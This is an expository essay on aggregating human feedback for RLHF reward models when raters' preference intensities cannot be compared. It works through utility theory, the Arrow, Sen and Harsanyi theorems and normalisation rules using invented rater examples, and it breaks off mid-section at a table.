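# Aggregating Human Feedback When Raters' Preference Intensities Are Not Comparable

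## What a rating says about strength of preference, and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it on a model that has already learned to predict text, to make the model follow instructions and to steer it away from answers that people find useless or harmful. The people who judge the responses, called raters, often disagree about which response is better. They also differ in how much the difference seems to matter to them. One rater may put two responses a few points apart on a hundred-point scale while another puts them at opposite ends. A company that trains one model for everybody has to settle such disagreements, and any settlement gives each rater's preferences some weight against everyone else's. Economists and philosophers studied this problem, which they call the interpersonal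 comparison of utility, long before language models existed. They still disagree about whether anyone can make such comparisons and, if so, how.

### From ratings to a trained model

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) outlines RLHF in three steps. First, people judge responses to a prompt, usually by picking the better of two, though some versions ask for a ranking or for scores. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a neural network that takes in a response and outputs a single number, so that its numbers match the judgements as closely as possible. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, until its responses earn high reward. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

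The need to trade one person off against another arises at the second step. A standard reward model gives each response one number, regardless of who rated it. This does no harm if all raters share a standard and differ only through lapses of attention, because fitting one number averages the lapses out. But some disagreements are real, and in those cases reward modelling "becomes a form of preference aggregation" (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*), whether or not anyone intends it.

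Conitzer and colleagues would rather have developers do the aggregating in the open. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the same set of responses and a voting rule merges the rankings before anyone fits a reward model. In another, developers predict each rater's scores separately and merge the scores just before the reinforcement learning. Whoever merges scores has to decide what ten of one person's points are worth in another person's points. Pairwise choices avoid the question by throwing the information away: a rater who barely prefers a response and a rater who finds the alternative appalling make the same click. (The usual way of fitting a reward model to such clicks, the Bradley–Terry model, ranks responses roughly by how often people prefer them to the others.)

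Some researchers do collect scores. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, got answers from up to four models, and placed every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on it. The researchers preferred a slider to a choice between answers partly because it lets people express how strongly they prefer an answer, and partly because scores can later be turned into rankings but not the reverse. They conceded that the slider demands more of raters, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that scores compare less well between people than rankings do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings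 from 1,396 participants. Within a single conversation, the median gap between the highest and lowest scores was 52 points, or about half the slider.

### Three raters and three responses

In an invented example, Ann, Ben and Cam score the same three responses, A, B and C, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 52 | 40 |
| Ben | 55 | 51 | 45 |
| Cam | 0 | 60 | 100 |
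| Sum | 115 | 163 | 185 |

Ann and Ben both rank A best and C worst, while Cam ranks them in the opposite order. Adding the raw scores makes C the winner, although two of the three raters like it least. Ann rates A 20 points above C and Ben rates it 10 points above, but Cam rates C 100 points above A, so C's total is 70 points higher than A's.

Giving Cam the preferred response seems like the decent thing to do if C matters enormously to Cam, while Ann and Ben would hardly notice the difference. Whether the scores show that their preferences differ this way depends on what the scores measure.

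### What the numbers mean for one person

Decision theorists use gambles to give such numbers a meaning. If Ann can choose between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with some probability and C otherwise, she will presumably take the lottery when the chance of A is 99% and keep B when it is 1%. She will be indifferent at some chance in between. If that chance is 60%, then B lies 60% of the way from C to A on Ann's own scale. Her scores fit this, since 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, which is her score for B. Ben's scores fit too (0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 45 = 51), and so do Cam's with A and C swapped, since B is as good to Cam as a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A.

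Numbers that match all of a person's choices among gambles in this way make up that person's utility function. Frank Ramsey suggested the method in 1926. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions has such a function and always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and must not have circular preferences. If one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as that outcome. Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, in the same proportion, must not change which one the person prefers.

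Real people break these conditions in experiments, so a utility function is an idealisation. A slider position is even further from a measured utility, because the participants in PRISM never saw a lottery. Critics have also long worried that choices among gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how strongly they like or dislike the outcomes. The example sets these problems aside and treats the scores of Ann, Ben and Cam as honest, noise-free utilities, but a difficulty remains.

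A utility function has no natural zero or unit. If we replace Ann's function u with a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, the expected value of every gamble changes from E to a·E + b, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. The two functions therefore represent the same preferences. Ann's 60, 52 and 40 could just as well be 1, 0.6 and 0, or 600, 520 and 400. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, and neither is the true temperature scale.

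The change preserves the ratio between two of Ann's own differences. Her step from B up to A is 8 points and her step from C up to B is 12, a ratio of two to three. On the 0-to-1 scale the steps are 0.4 and 0.6, which is the same ratio, because subtracting removes b and dividing removes a. So it makes sense to say that Ann's preference for A over B is two-thirds as strong as her preference for B over C. Preference intensity in this strict sense compares one person's preferences with each other.

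The same comparison does not work between two people. Cam's difference between C and A is 100 and Ann's is 20, which suggests that Cam cares five times as much. But each person's function has its own a, and nothing makes the two equal, so they do not cancel. Choosing different units for each function can turn the five into fifty or a half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives the example of two people who rank three holidays in the same order, with Cardiff at the top, and accept exactly the same lotteries among them. One may still be thrilled by Cardiff while the other finds it only the least bad of three poor options.

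For the raw sum the consequences are severe. The table below multiplies Cam's scores by three different numbers and leaves Ann and Ben alone.

| Cam's scores for A, B, C | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 60, 100 | 115 | 163 | 185 | C |
| 0, 18, 30 | 115 | 121 | 115 | B |
| 0, 6, 10 | 115 | 109 | 95 | A |

Cam would accept and refuse the same gambles in every row. But any of the three responses can win, depending on the unit used for Cam's utilities, which Cam's preferences don't determine. Adding raw scores therefore violates scale invariance, the requirement that multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number leave the collective ranking unchanged. Theorists who find this dependence on units unacceptable insist on this requirement.

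### Order, differences and levels

Utilities of this kind carry what economists call cardinal information. Ordinal information is limited to the order of the options, so any scores that rank A above B and B above C represent Ann's preferences equally well, whether they are 3, 2 and 1 or 60, 59 and 2. With only ordinal information, we can't distinguish Ann from Ben, and we know only that Cam ranks the options in the reverse order.

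Averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless, even for one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares a pair of options numbered 2 and 4 with a pair numbered 0 and 5. If the two options in each pair are equally likely, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of the options but raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's 3. Averaging or adding therefore requires at least cardinal numbers, and even those are not enough for adding across people.

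The missing comparison could be one of levels or one of units. A comparison of levels has the form "Ann is at least as well off with A as Cam is with B". A comparison of units has the form "Cam gains five times as much from a switch from A to C as Ann loses". In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry, people with cardinal utilities and no comparability each have their own scale factor a and constant b. To make units comparable, everyone must share the same a, though each person may keep their own b. To compare levels as well, everyone must also share the same b.

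Different rules need different comparisons. Adding needs units only. If Cam's scores all rose by 60, every total would rise by 60 and C would still win. Levels matter to a rule such as maximin, which picks the response whose worst-off rater does best. On the raw scores maximin picks B, where the lowest score is Ben's 51, against a low of 0 for A and 40 for C. With 60 added to each of Cam's scores, the lowest score for A becomes Ben's 55, and maximin switches to A. The shift that leaves the sum's choice alone overturns maximin's, and neither rule can get what it needs from three people's separate choices among gambles. (Nor do cardinal utilities without comparisons offer a way round the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining rankings, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970.)

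### Does Cam care more?

One remedy is to rescale each rater's scores so that their worst response gets 0, their best gets 1, and the one in between keeps its relative position.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cam | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0.216 | 0 |

Ann and Ben now have identical scores, and adding everyone's scores makes A the winner. Multiplying them makes B the winner, because A gets a zero from Cam, C gets zeros from Ann and Ben, and any zero makes the whole product zero. Including the raw sum, three rules pick three different winners from the same preferences. All three rules have serious defenders, at least under some reading of what the scores mean.

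The raw sum and the range-normalised sum differ in how they treat Cam's 100 points. Cam may care more than the others. The prompt might concern an illness that Cam has and that Ann and Ben have only read about, in which case rescaling Cam's ratings to the same range as everyone else's discards the most important fact in the table. Or Cam may simply use more of the slider. Some people take "Terrible" and "Perfect" to mean the worst and best of the responses in front of them. Others save the ends for something vile or flawless, so their ratings stay away from both. If Cam rates the first way and Ann the second, they may care equally, or Ann may care more.

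Cam may also be exaggerating, since raters can spread their scores widely as a tactic to move the average. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest 3 would make the average 5, but reporting 0 would lower it to 4, which is closer to the 3 the rater wants.

A rater's scores can also have a narrow spread because the responses were nearly alike. Kirk and colleagues found smaller gaps between scores in the later turns of a conversation, when participants were comparing two answers from the same model. But similarity between responses cannot explain Ann's and Ben's narrow spreads, because they scored the same three responses as Cam.

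Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, find a version of this problem in the standard theory. Its rules turn people's numbers into a collective ranking, so the theory cannot distinguish a real change in someone's well-being from a change in the scale that measures it. Suppose Cam scores the same responses again next month and gives them 0, 6 and 10. Cam may have stopped caring much about the subject, or may have started using the slider more sparingly. In either case, a developer who adds raw scores will switch from C to A, and one who puts everybody on the same range will stay with A.

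## The view that intensities without comparisons do not help

We can't tell from Cam's choices alone whether Cam cares less this month or has merely started to use the slider more sparingly. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle such a question. Choices show the order in which a person ranks things, but nobody chooses between feeling their own satisfaction and feeling someone else's. Introspection doesn't help either, because each of us can observe only our own mind. Robbins recalled the story of a Brahmin who objected to counting everybody equally because, he claimed, he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the man but could think of no way to prove him wrong. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists admitted that this was an ethical assumption.

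Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and added that measuring a single person's utility has no meaning for welfare comparisons either. Someone who accepts Robbins's argument might still resist the addition. It is a fact about Ann that B lies 60% of the way from C to A, and finding it out takes no look into Cam's mind, so perhaps facts of this kind could help to settle her disagreement with Cam. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that under Arrow's conditions they can't. (Sen took this as a reason to bring comparisons in, where Arrow had wanted to keep them out.)

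### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that combine everyone's rankings of the options into one collective ranking, and he imposed five conditions on them. The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings (universal domain), and its output must be a complete ranking without cycles (ordering). If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking must put x above y (the Pareto condition). The collective ranking of x and y may depend only on people's preferences between x and y (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Finally, there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule satisfies all five conditions.

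Majority voting meets four of the five conditions, but it can rank responses in a circle. Suppose that one rater ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model can't reproduce this circle, because it gives each response a single number. Most familiar voting methods that avoid circles break independence instead.

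Independence has a practical defence, although it is the condition people most often want to drop. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, points out that without independence, someone can reverse the order of two options by changing how people evaluate a third. A developer might reasonably want the ranking of two responses not to depend on what else was in the batch.

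### Why only the order survives

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so his result might be due to the information that rankings leave out. Sen restored that information by basing the rule on each person's whole utility function. Independence then requires the collective ranking of x and y to be the same in any two situations where everyone's utilities for x and for y are the same. Adding utilities satisfies this condition, since the totals for x and y depend only on those utilities. The difficulty comes from Sen's second requirement, which extends scale invariance to cover each person's arbitrary zero as well as the arbitrary unit.

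The proof combines the two requirements. The table shows the three raters' scores for A and C converted into a second set, in which Ann and Ben feel strongly and Cam hardly cares.

| | First scores for A, C | Multiply by | Then add | Second scores for A, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60, 40 | 4 | −150 | 90, 10 |
| Ben | 55, 45 | 10 | −450 | 100, 0 |
| Cam | 0, 100 | 0.01 | 50 | 50, 51 |

Adding the scores puts C above A in the first case, by 185 to 115, and A above C in the second, by 240 to 61. But each person's second pair of scores is the first pair in different units, so a rule that ignores units and zeros has to rank A and C the same way both times. The rescaling also changes the scores for B (Ann's 52 becomes 58). If Ann's second score for B were 5 or 95 instead, the ranking of A and C would still be the same, because under independence the rule cannot use scores for B to rank them.

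The same method works for any two pairs of numbers in the same order. Multiplying by a = (r − s)/(p − q) and adding b = r − a·p turns p and q into r and s, and a is positive exactly when r and s are in the same order as p and q. If a rater is indifferent, so that p = q and r = s, adding a constant is enough. The collective ranking of two responses can therefore depend only on who prefers which, and with three or more responses, Arrow's theorem leaves dictatorship as the only possible rule.

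Ann's intensities are lost when a rule has to judge responses two at a time. Her utilities place B 60% of the way from C to A, and this stays true if the zero and unit of her scale change. But it is a fact about three responses, so a rule that considers only two at a time can't use it. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary, her utilities for any two responses show only how she ranks them.

One could object that the proof considers only pairs of sure outcomes, even though the numbers got their meaning from gambles. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) compares several later theorems that answer this objection. In 1977, Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler published the one with the weakest independence condition. It lets the collective preferences among gambles on A, B and C depend on everything in people's preferences among gambles on those three responses,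 so the rule may use Ann's 60%, but it requires the collective preferences to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions too. With four or more options, the only rules left copy one person's preferences, so looking at more than two responses at a time is not enough to make intensities useful. Paul Samuelson had conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's result would carry over to such preferences, and in 1980 Aanund Hylland showed that Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem holds without their continuity assumption.

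### What each kind of comparison would permit

If people's utilities are comparable in some respect, other rules become available. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in 1977, and Kevin Roberts in 1980, worked out which ones. The table below follows the summary by Hall and colleagues, restated for utilities instead of costs. It assumes universal domain, ordering, the Pareto condition and independence. It also assumes that the rule treats everyone alike and doesn't respond abruptly to small changes in utilities.

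| What people's utilities share | Changes that must not affect the ranking | What can be compared between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: separate units and zeros | a·u + b, with each person's own a and b | Nothing | None |
| A common unit | a·u + b, with the same a for everyone | Gains and losses | The sum |
| Comparable levels only | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Who is worse off | The utility of the person in a fixed position, such as the worst-off |
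| A common unit and zero | a·u + b, with the same a and b for everyone | Levels, gains and losses | The average plus an adjustment for inequality |

The third row covers some odd rules, such as judging each response by its best-off rater or by its median rater. Reaching maximin, which judges each response by its worst-off rater, requires an extra principle that favours transfers from the better-off to the worse-off.

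The size of the adjustment in the last row is a choice. One permitted rule weights the average score by 1 − g and the lowest score by g. On the raw scores of Ann, Ben and Cam, response B averages 54.3 with a low of 51, and response C averages 61.7 with a low of 40. C wins if g is below 0.4 and B wins if it is above, so even full comparability doesn't settle which response to prefer.

Some rules require only that raters' scales share a zero point. If a negative number means "unacceptable" for everyone, a developer can count how many raters find each response unacceptable and choose the one with the fewest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this rule, with one fixed person to break ties, among the ways around Arrow's theorem. The rule does not need a common unit because it ignores how bad an unacceptable response is.

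The first row affects attempts to define an aligned AI. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) defines an agent as aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise society's expected welfare, with later welfare counting for less. This definition requires some form of comparability between people's welfare. The paper's table lists "Impossibility" for the case where each person's welfare has its own unit and zero, so in that case the definition gives the agent no measure of society's welfare to maximise.

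A sceptic can accept the whole table, since it shows what would follow from comparisons without showing whether anyone can make them. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), critics often raise this objection to the research that Sen began, arguing that it assumes comparability without making clear when the assumption is justified.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that seems to get round all of this. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the collective preferences do too, and that whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the collective is indifferent as well. Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. It follows that the collective utility function has the form

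U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + constant,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' utility functions and the weights w₁ to wₙ are the same for every outcome.

If the collective is indifferent whenever everyone is, its utility for a gamble can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two gambles half and half averages those lists and also averages the collective utilities, because the collective maximises expected utility. Only a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant, has this property for every mixture. If the collective must also share any unanimous preference, none of the weights can be negative.

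If the weights vary between outcomes, the total can favor an option that every rater likes less, as in an example from the comments on the forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want on reflection.) Alice rates a cure for prostate cancer 10 and a cure for breast cancer 15, while Bob rates them 100 and 150, so both prefer the breast cancer cure. Suppose we double Alice's weight for breast cancer and Bob's for prostate cancer, because each disease mostly affects one sex. The prostate cancer cure then wins, with 10 + 200 = 210 against 30 + 150 = 180.

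Harsanyi's theorem requires fixed weights but doesn't determine them. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) says they "may be arbitrarily chosen". People's preferences don't determine them either, because a weight is meaningless until the unit of utility is fixed. Dividing Cam's utilities by ten and multiplying Cam's weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Lowering Cam's weight alone has the same effect as scaling down Cam's utilities. Such rescaling could make any of the three responses win, and every resulting sum satisfies all the theorem's assumptions.

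Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining a decision-maker who has the same chance of turning out to be anybody. But equal weights determine the winner only after someone has made the units comparable. Until then, the winner still depends on Cam's unit, as it did for the raw sum.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Sen's, because it concerns one set of preferences at a time, so the weights may change when people's preferences do, as Brandl and Brandt note. The impossibility would still apply to a rule that had to choose weights for every possible set of preferences while respecting independence and ignoring units.

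The theorem still holds approximately when its assumptions fail slightly, as they surely do in practice, so the sceptics can't dismiss it on those grounds. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) assumes only that if everyone finds x at least as good as y, the collective utility of x falls short of that of y by no more than some amount ε. He proves that the collective utility function then lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum at every outcome.

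In one of his examples, two people have exactly opposite preferences about the first of three outcomes, and both are indifferent between the second and the third. Suppose the decision-maker assigns the three outcomes utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. This departs from the unanimous indifference by 0.1, and the closest weighted sum is off by 0.05. If the second outcome got 0 instead, the departure would equal the decision-maker's whole range of utilities, and the guarantee would rule nothing out.

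Nascimento also points out that changing the units of the individuals' utilities does not affect his results. So a decision-maker who nearly respects unanimity nearly maximises a weighted sum of those utilities, but the weights are as undetermined as before.

### What each way out gives up

A usable rule has to violate at least one of Arrow's and Sen's conditions. One option is to drop universal domain and restrict which preferences people may have. If the options can be placed on a single line so that each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite, majority voting never produces a cycle. Preferences over gambles require a stricter restriction. Brandl and Brandt show that a rule that treats everyone alike can then meet Arrow's other conditions only if each person sorts the options into two classes and is indifferent within each. The only rule that works is approval voting,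 which counts how many people put an option in their upper class. That would suit raters who see responses as simply good or bad, but not Ann, who places B strictly between A and C.

Giving up a proper collective ranking allows majority voting, which can produce cycles. The alternatives are to give up independence or the requirement to ignore units. Rescaling every rater's scores to the same range, or multiplying gains measured from a fixed benchmark, gives up independence in its full form. Adding utilities in a common unit keeps independence but gives up the requirement to ignore units, because it relies on comparisons between people.

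Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, identify another assumption that Arrow made but did not list. He assumed that one collective ranking determines the choice from every set of options, so removing an option never changes the order of the rest. They prove that no rule can combine this assumption and independence with expected-utility preferences, equal treatment and a strong version of the Pareto condition, and they argue for dropping this assumption, independence or both.

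Their case against independence starts from an example by David Pearce. Five kindergarten children face two outcomes. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth, who has a fatal illness, dies a long and terrifying death. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x. A rule that satisfies independence and ignores units must treat this choice the same way as any other four-to-one split, including one over the colour of the classroom walls.

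Peitler and Schlag add four more outcomes, in each of which one of the healthy children dies instead. Each child's utility function now shows how little one extra toy matters compared with that child's own life, and it becomes obvious that y is better. This is a good reason to let a rule take into account outcomes other than the two being compared. A sceptic can still reply that the extra outcomes only compare each child's toy with the same child's life. To conclude that the fifth child's death outweighs four toys, one also has to assume that the five lives matter to roughly the same degree, which is a comparison between people. Hardly anyone would refuse to make that comparison, including Robbins, though he would have called it an ethical judgment.

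### Whether aggregate preferences give AI a target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the sceptics' argument against the idea that AI should satisfy humanity's aggregate preferences. They imagine a single powerful system that infers what everyone wants, estimates a social welfare function and maximises it. Such a function requires that each person's preferences fit a utility function and that these utility functions be comparable. They doubt both. People find some options impossible to compare and want different things at different times, so even one person's preferences may not fit a utility function, and comparisons between people make the problem worse. They grant that some comparisons are easy, such as weighing the inconvenience of wearing a mask against another person's severe illness. But in their view every such comparison needs "further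 normative justification", which utility theory can't provide. They would rather have AI systems follow norms that suit the systems' roles and that the people affected could agree on.

The forum post on Harsanyi's theorem contains a reply to them, though it wasn't written as one. If an AI's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and it never goes against a preference everyone shares, then it acts as if it were maximising some weighted sum of people's utilities, whether or not its designers thought about weights. An AI that maximises no such sum will choose something worse for everyone in some possible situation. By this argument, designers who decline to compare people still end up with weights that nobody has examined.

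The reply depends on its first premise, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. A commenter on the post supports them with an example. One agent wants at least 90% of the universe made into paperclips and another wants it made into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of getting its way. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than fighting would has to prefer a coin toss between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximiser can have this preference, because a coin toss between two outcomes is never worth more to it than the better of the two. So a concern for fairness can conflict with Harsanyi's assumptions even when everybody's preferences are clear.

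Dropping the premise doesn't remove the need for comparisons, however. For judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes give all the weight to the person with the strongest dispreference. Finding that person requires comparing how strongly different people object, and the basis for that comparison is what is in question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection does defeat the idea that preferences alone determine what an AI should aim at, but not the approach of a developer who chooses the weights openly and can give reasons for them. Their own proposal for harm needs reasons of the same kind.

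## The view that every rater should be put on the same range

A developer who has to justify the weights in Harsanyi's sum might start from the idea that no rater should have more influence than another. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call this the principle of equal say. They mostly discuss a person who has to weigh several moral theories without knowing which is true, but the problem has the same form when people disagree. Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so we can choose units that make everyone's utilities equally spread out before adding them. This is called normalisation.

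People normalise for different reasons. Some believe that everyone's best outcomes are equally good and everyone's worst outcomes equally bad. Others accept that one person may care far more than the rest, but think it unfair to let that person dominate every decision. One could also think that there is no fact about who cares more, and see normalisation as reasonable terms for an agreement. If we found that a bad answer hurts Cam more than Ann, this would refute the first view but not the argument from fairness.

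### Dividing by the range

The simplest measure of spread is the range, the distance between a person's best and worst responses. The range-normalised sum, also called relative utilitarianism, replaces each utility u(x) with

(u(x) − worst) / (best − worst)

and adds the results. On the scores of Ann, Ben and Cam it picks A.

Subtracting the worst score lowers a rater's contribution to every total by the same amount, so only the division affects the ranking. The rule is therefore a Harsanyi weighted sum with each person's weight set to 1 divided by their range. Ann's weight is 1/20, Ben's is 1/10 and Cam's is 1/100, so one of Ben's points counts as much as two of Ann's or ten of Cam's. Shrinking someone's scores raises their weight by the same factor, so the rule satisfies scale invariance. It violates independence because a third response can change someone's range and therefore their weight.

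Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that other scales are just as symmetrical, such as one that gives everyone's worst option 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued instead that putting everyone on the same range is the only way to compare people's utilities, if utility measures strength of preference. Economists have since tried to settle the matter by listing conditions that a fair rule should meet and proving that only one rule meets them all.

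### Why the weights come out equal

The best-known result of this kind is in Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), which weakens Arrow's conditions and proves that only the range-normalised sum satisfies the weaker set. The main change is to let the collective ranking respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Arrow's independence condition prevents.

*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) illustrates the effect of the change with an example in which one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and α, and another's are 0, 1 and α. Under Arrow's condition, the collective ranking must be the same for every α between 0 and 1. But the third option is a good compromise if α is 0.9 and a poor one if α is 0.1. The range-normalised sum is 1 for each of the first two options and 2α for the third, so the third option ranks first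 when α is above 0.5 and last when it is below.

*Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995), a companion paper, makes it easier to see why the weights are equal. It assumes that individual and collective preferences fit expected utility, and adds three conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Pareto | Divide the raters into two groups. If each group's combined preferences favour x over y, everyone's combined preferences must too. | Changing Cam's weight because of what Ann and Ben happen to prefer |
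| Anonymity | Swapping two raters' preferences leaves the collective ranking unchanged. | Extra weight for a particular person, such as an expert |
| Weak independence | If everyone finds a response exactly as good as the same gamble among the others, it has no effect on how the others rank. | Weights that depend on how many responses fall in the middle of someone's range |

Harsanyi's theorem already implies a weighted sum, but each weight could still depend on everybody's preferences. Extended Pareto makes Ann's weight depend only on her own preferences. Weak independence then makes it depend only on which expected utilities she could get from the responses and from gambles among them. Gambles between A and C can give her any value from 40 to 60, so only the two ends of that interval matter. Adding a constant to all her utilities moves the interval without changing her preferences, so her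 weight can depend only on the interval's length, which is 20. Doubling her utilities doubles that length without changing her preferences, so it must halve her weight. Ann's weight is therefore some constant divided by 20, and anonymity makes the constant the same for everyone.

The proof starts without any comparisons between people and ends with full comparability. Dhillon thinks all the conditions contribute to this, but singles out anonymity because it forbids using a different scale for each person. Two people with identical preferences over gambles must get identical weights, even if one of them feels everything ten times as intensely. Robbins made a similar assumption on ethical grounds.

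Dhillon and Mertens used a continuity condition where the companion paper uses Extended Pareto, and Dhillon admits that continuity has no clear ethical interpretation. The companion paper's theorem needs at least four options and enough variety in people's preferences. Peitler and Schlag point out that Dhillon and Mertens's theorem doesn't yield the rule when some people have identical or exactly opposed preferences. Ann and Ben have identical preferences over three responses, so neither proof strictly covers them.

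### Opposed preferences and different beliefs

Arguments for equal weights can also work with one set of preferences at a time, as Harsanyi's did. Peitler and Schlag list several, the latest by Edi Karni and John Weymark, who add an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's assumptions. The condition applies when, for example, one person prefers x to y, another prefers y to x, and everyone else is indifferent. If each preference covers 30% of that person's range, the collective must be indifferent too. Harsanyi's sum can be equal for x and y only if both people have the same weight on the 0-to-1 scale.

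The argument applies to everyone only if each person cares about some choice between gambles to which all the others are indifferent. Ann and Ben fail this test too, since whatever matters to one matters to the other. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their condition compares people by taking a share of someone's range as the right measure of strength, and by treating people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. Their proof won't persuade anyone who rejects this comparison, but it reduces the dispute to a case with two people, where it is easier to see what one is agreeing to.

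Brandl extends the rule to people who disagree about facts as well as values. In one of Brandl's examples, restated here in terms of the weather, two people choose between a sure outcome and a bet that pays one prize if it rains and another if it stays dry. The first person thinks rain is 90% likely and gives the rain prize a utility of 1, the dry prize 0 and the sure outcome 0.9. The second thinks rain is only 10% likely and gives them 0, 1 and 0.8. The first is indifferent and the second prefers the bet, by 0.9 to 0.8. Taking the bet therefore seems to leave nobody worse off, but the two value it for incompatible reasons, because each expects to get the prize that the other considers worthless.

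Brandl's rule averages the probabilities and adds the normalised utilities. Rain then has a probability of 50%, either prize has a total utility of 1, and the sure outcome has 1.7, so the group should refuse the bet. Both people would also refuse it if they accepted the average probability. To get this result, Brandl has to restrict the Pareto condition to agreement that doesn't depend on differences in belief. The full condition would make the collective preferences match one person's, unless everyone shared the same beliefs or the same utilities. Brandl's other conditions allow each person any fixed positive weight, and anonymity again makes the weights equal.

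### Which outcomes set the range

*Quantifying Inefficiency*, by Yannai Gonczarowski and Ella Segev, measures how far an outcome falls short of the best available one. The measure must satisfy anonymity and a Pareto condition, a gamble's inefficiency must equal the average inefficiency of its outcomes, every situation must contain some outcome with zero inefficiency, and duplicating the whole population must make no difference. Together with a version of independence for differences in inefficiency, these conditions determine the measure completely, except for its unit. An outcome's inefficiency is the highest achievable average normalised utility minus the outcome's own average. For Ann, Ben and Cam, outcomes A, B and C have averages of 0.667, 0.6 and 0.333, so their inefficiencies are 0, 0.067 and 0.333.

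Unlike the usual normalisation, theirs sets a person's range using only outcomes on the Pareto frontier, meaning those where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A response that everybody finds worse than some other response therefore has no effect on the weights. Under the ordinary range-normalised sum, such a response can stretch one rater's range more than another's and change the winner, which led Arrow to call that rule "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951. In the three-rater example, all the responses are on the frontier, so the two versions agree.

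### Variance instead of range

A rater's range depends only on their highest and lowest scores, whereas variance normalisation uses every score. It divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. This changes nothing for Ann, Ben and Cam, because all three place B 60% of the way from their worst response to their best. The two methods give different results for two more invented raters, Dee and Eli.

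| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 100 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 34.0 |
| Eli | 75 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 46.6 |

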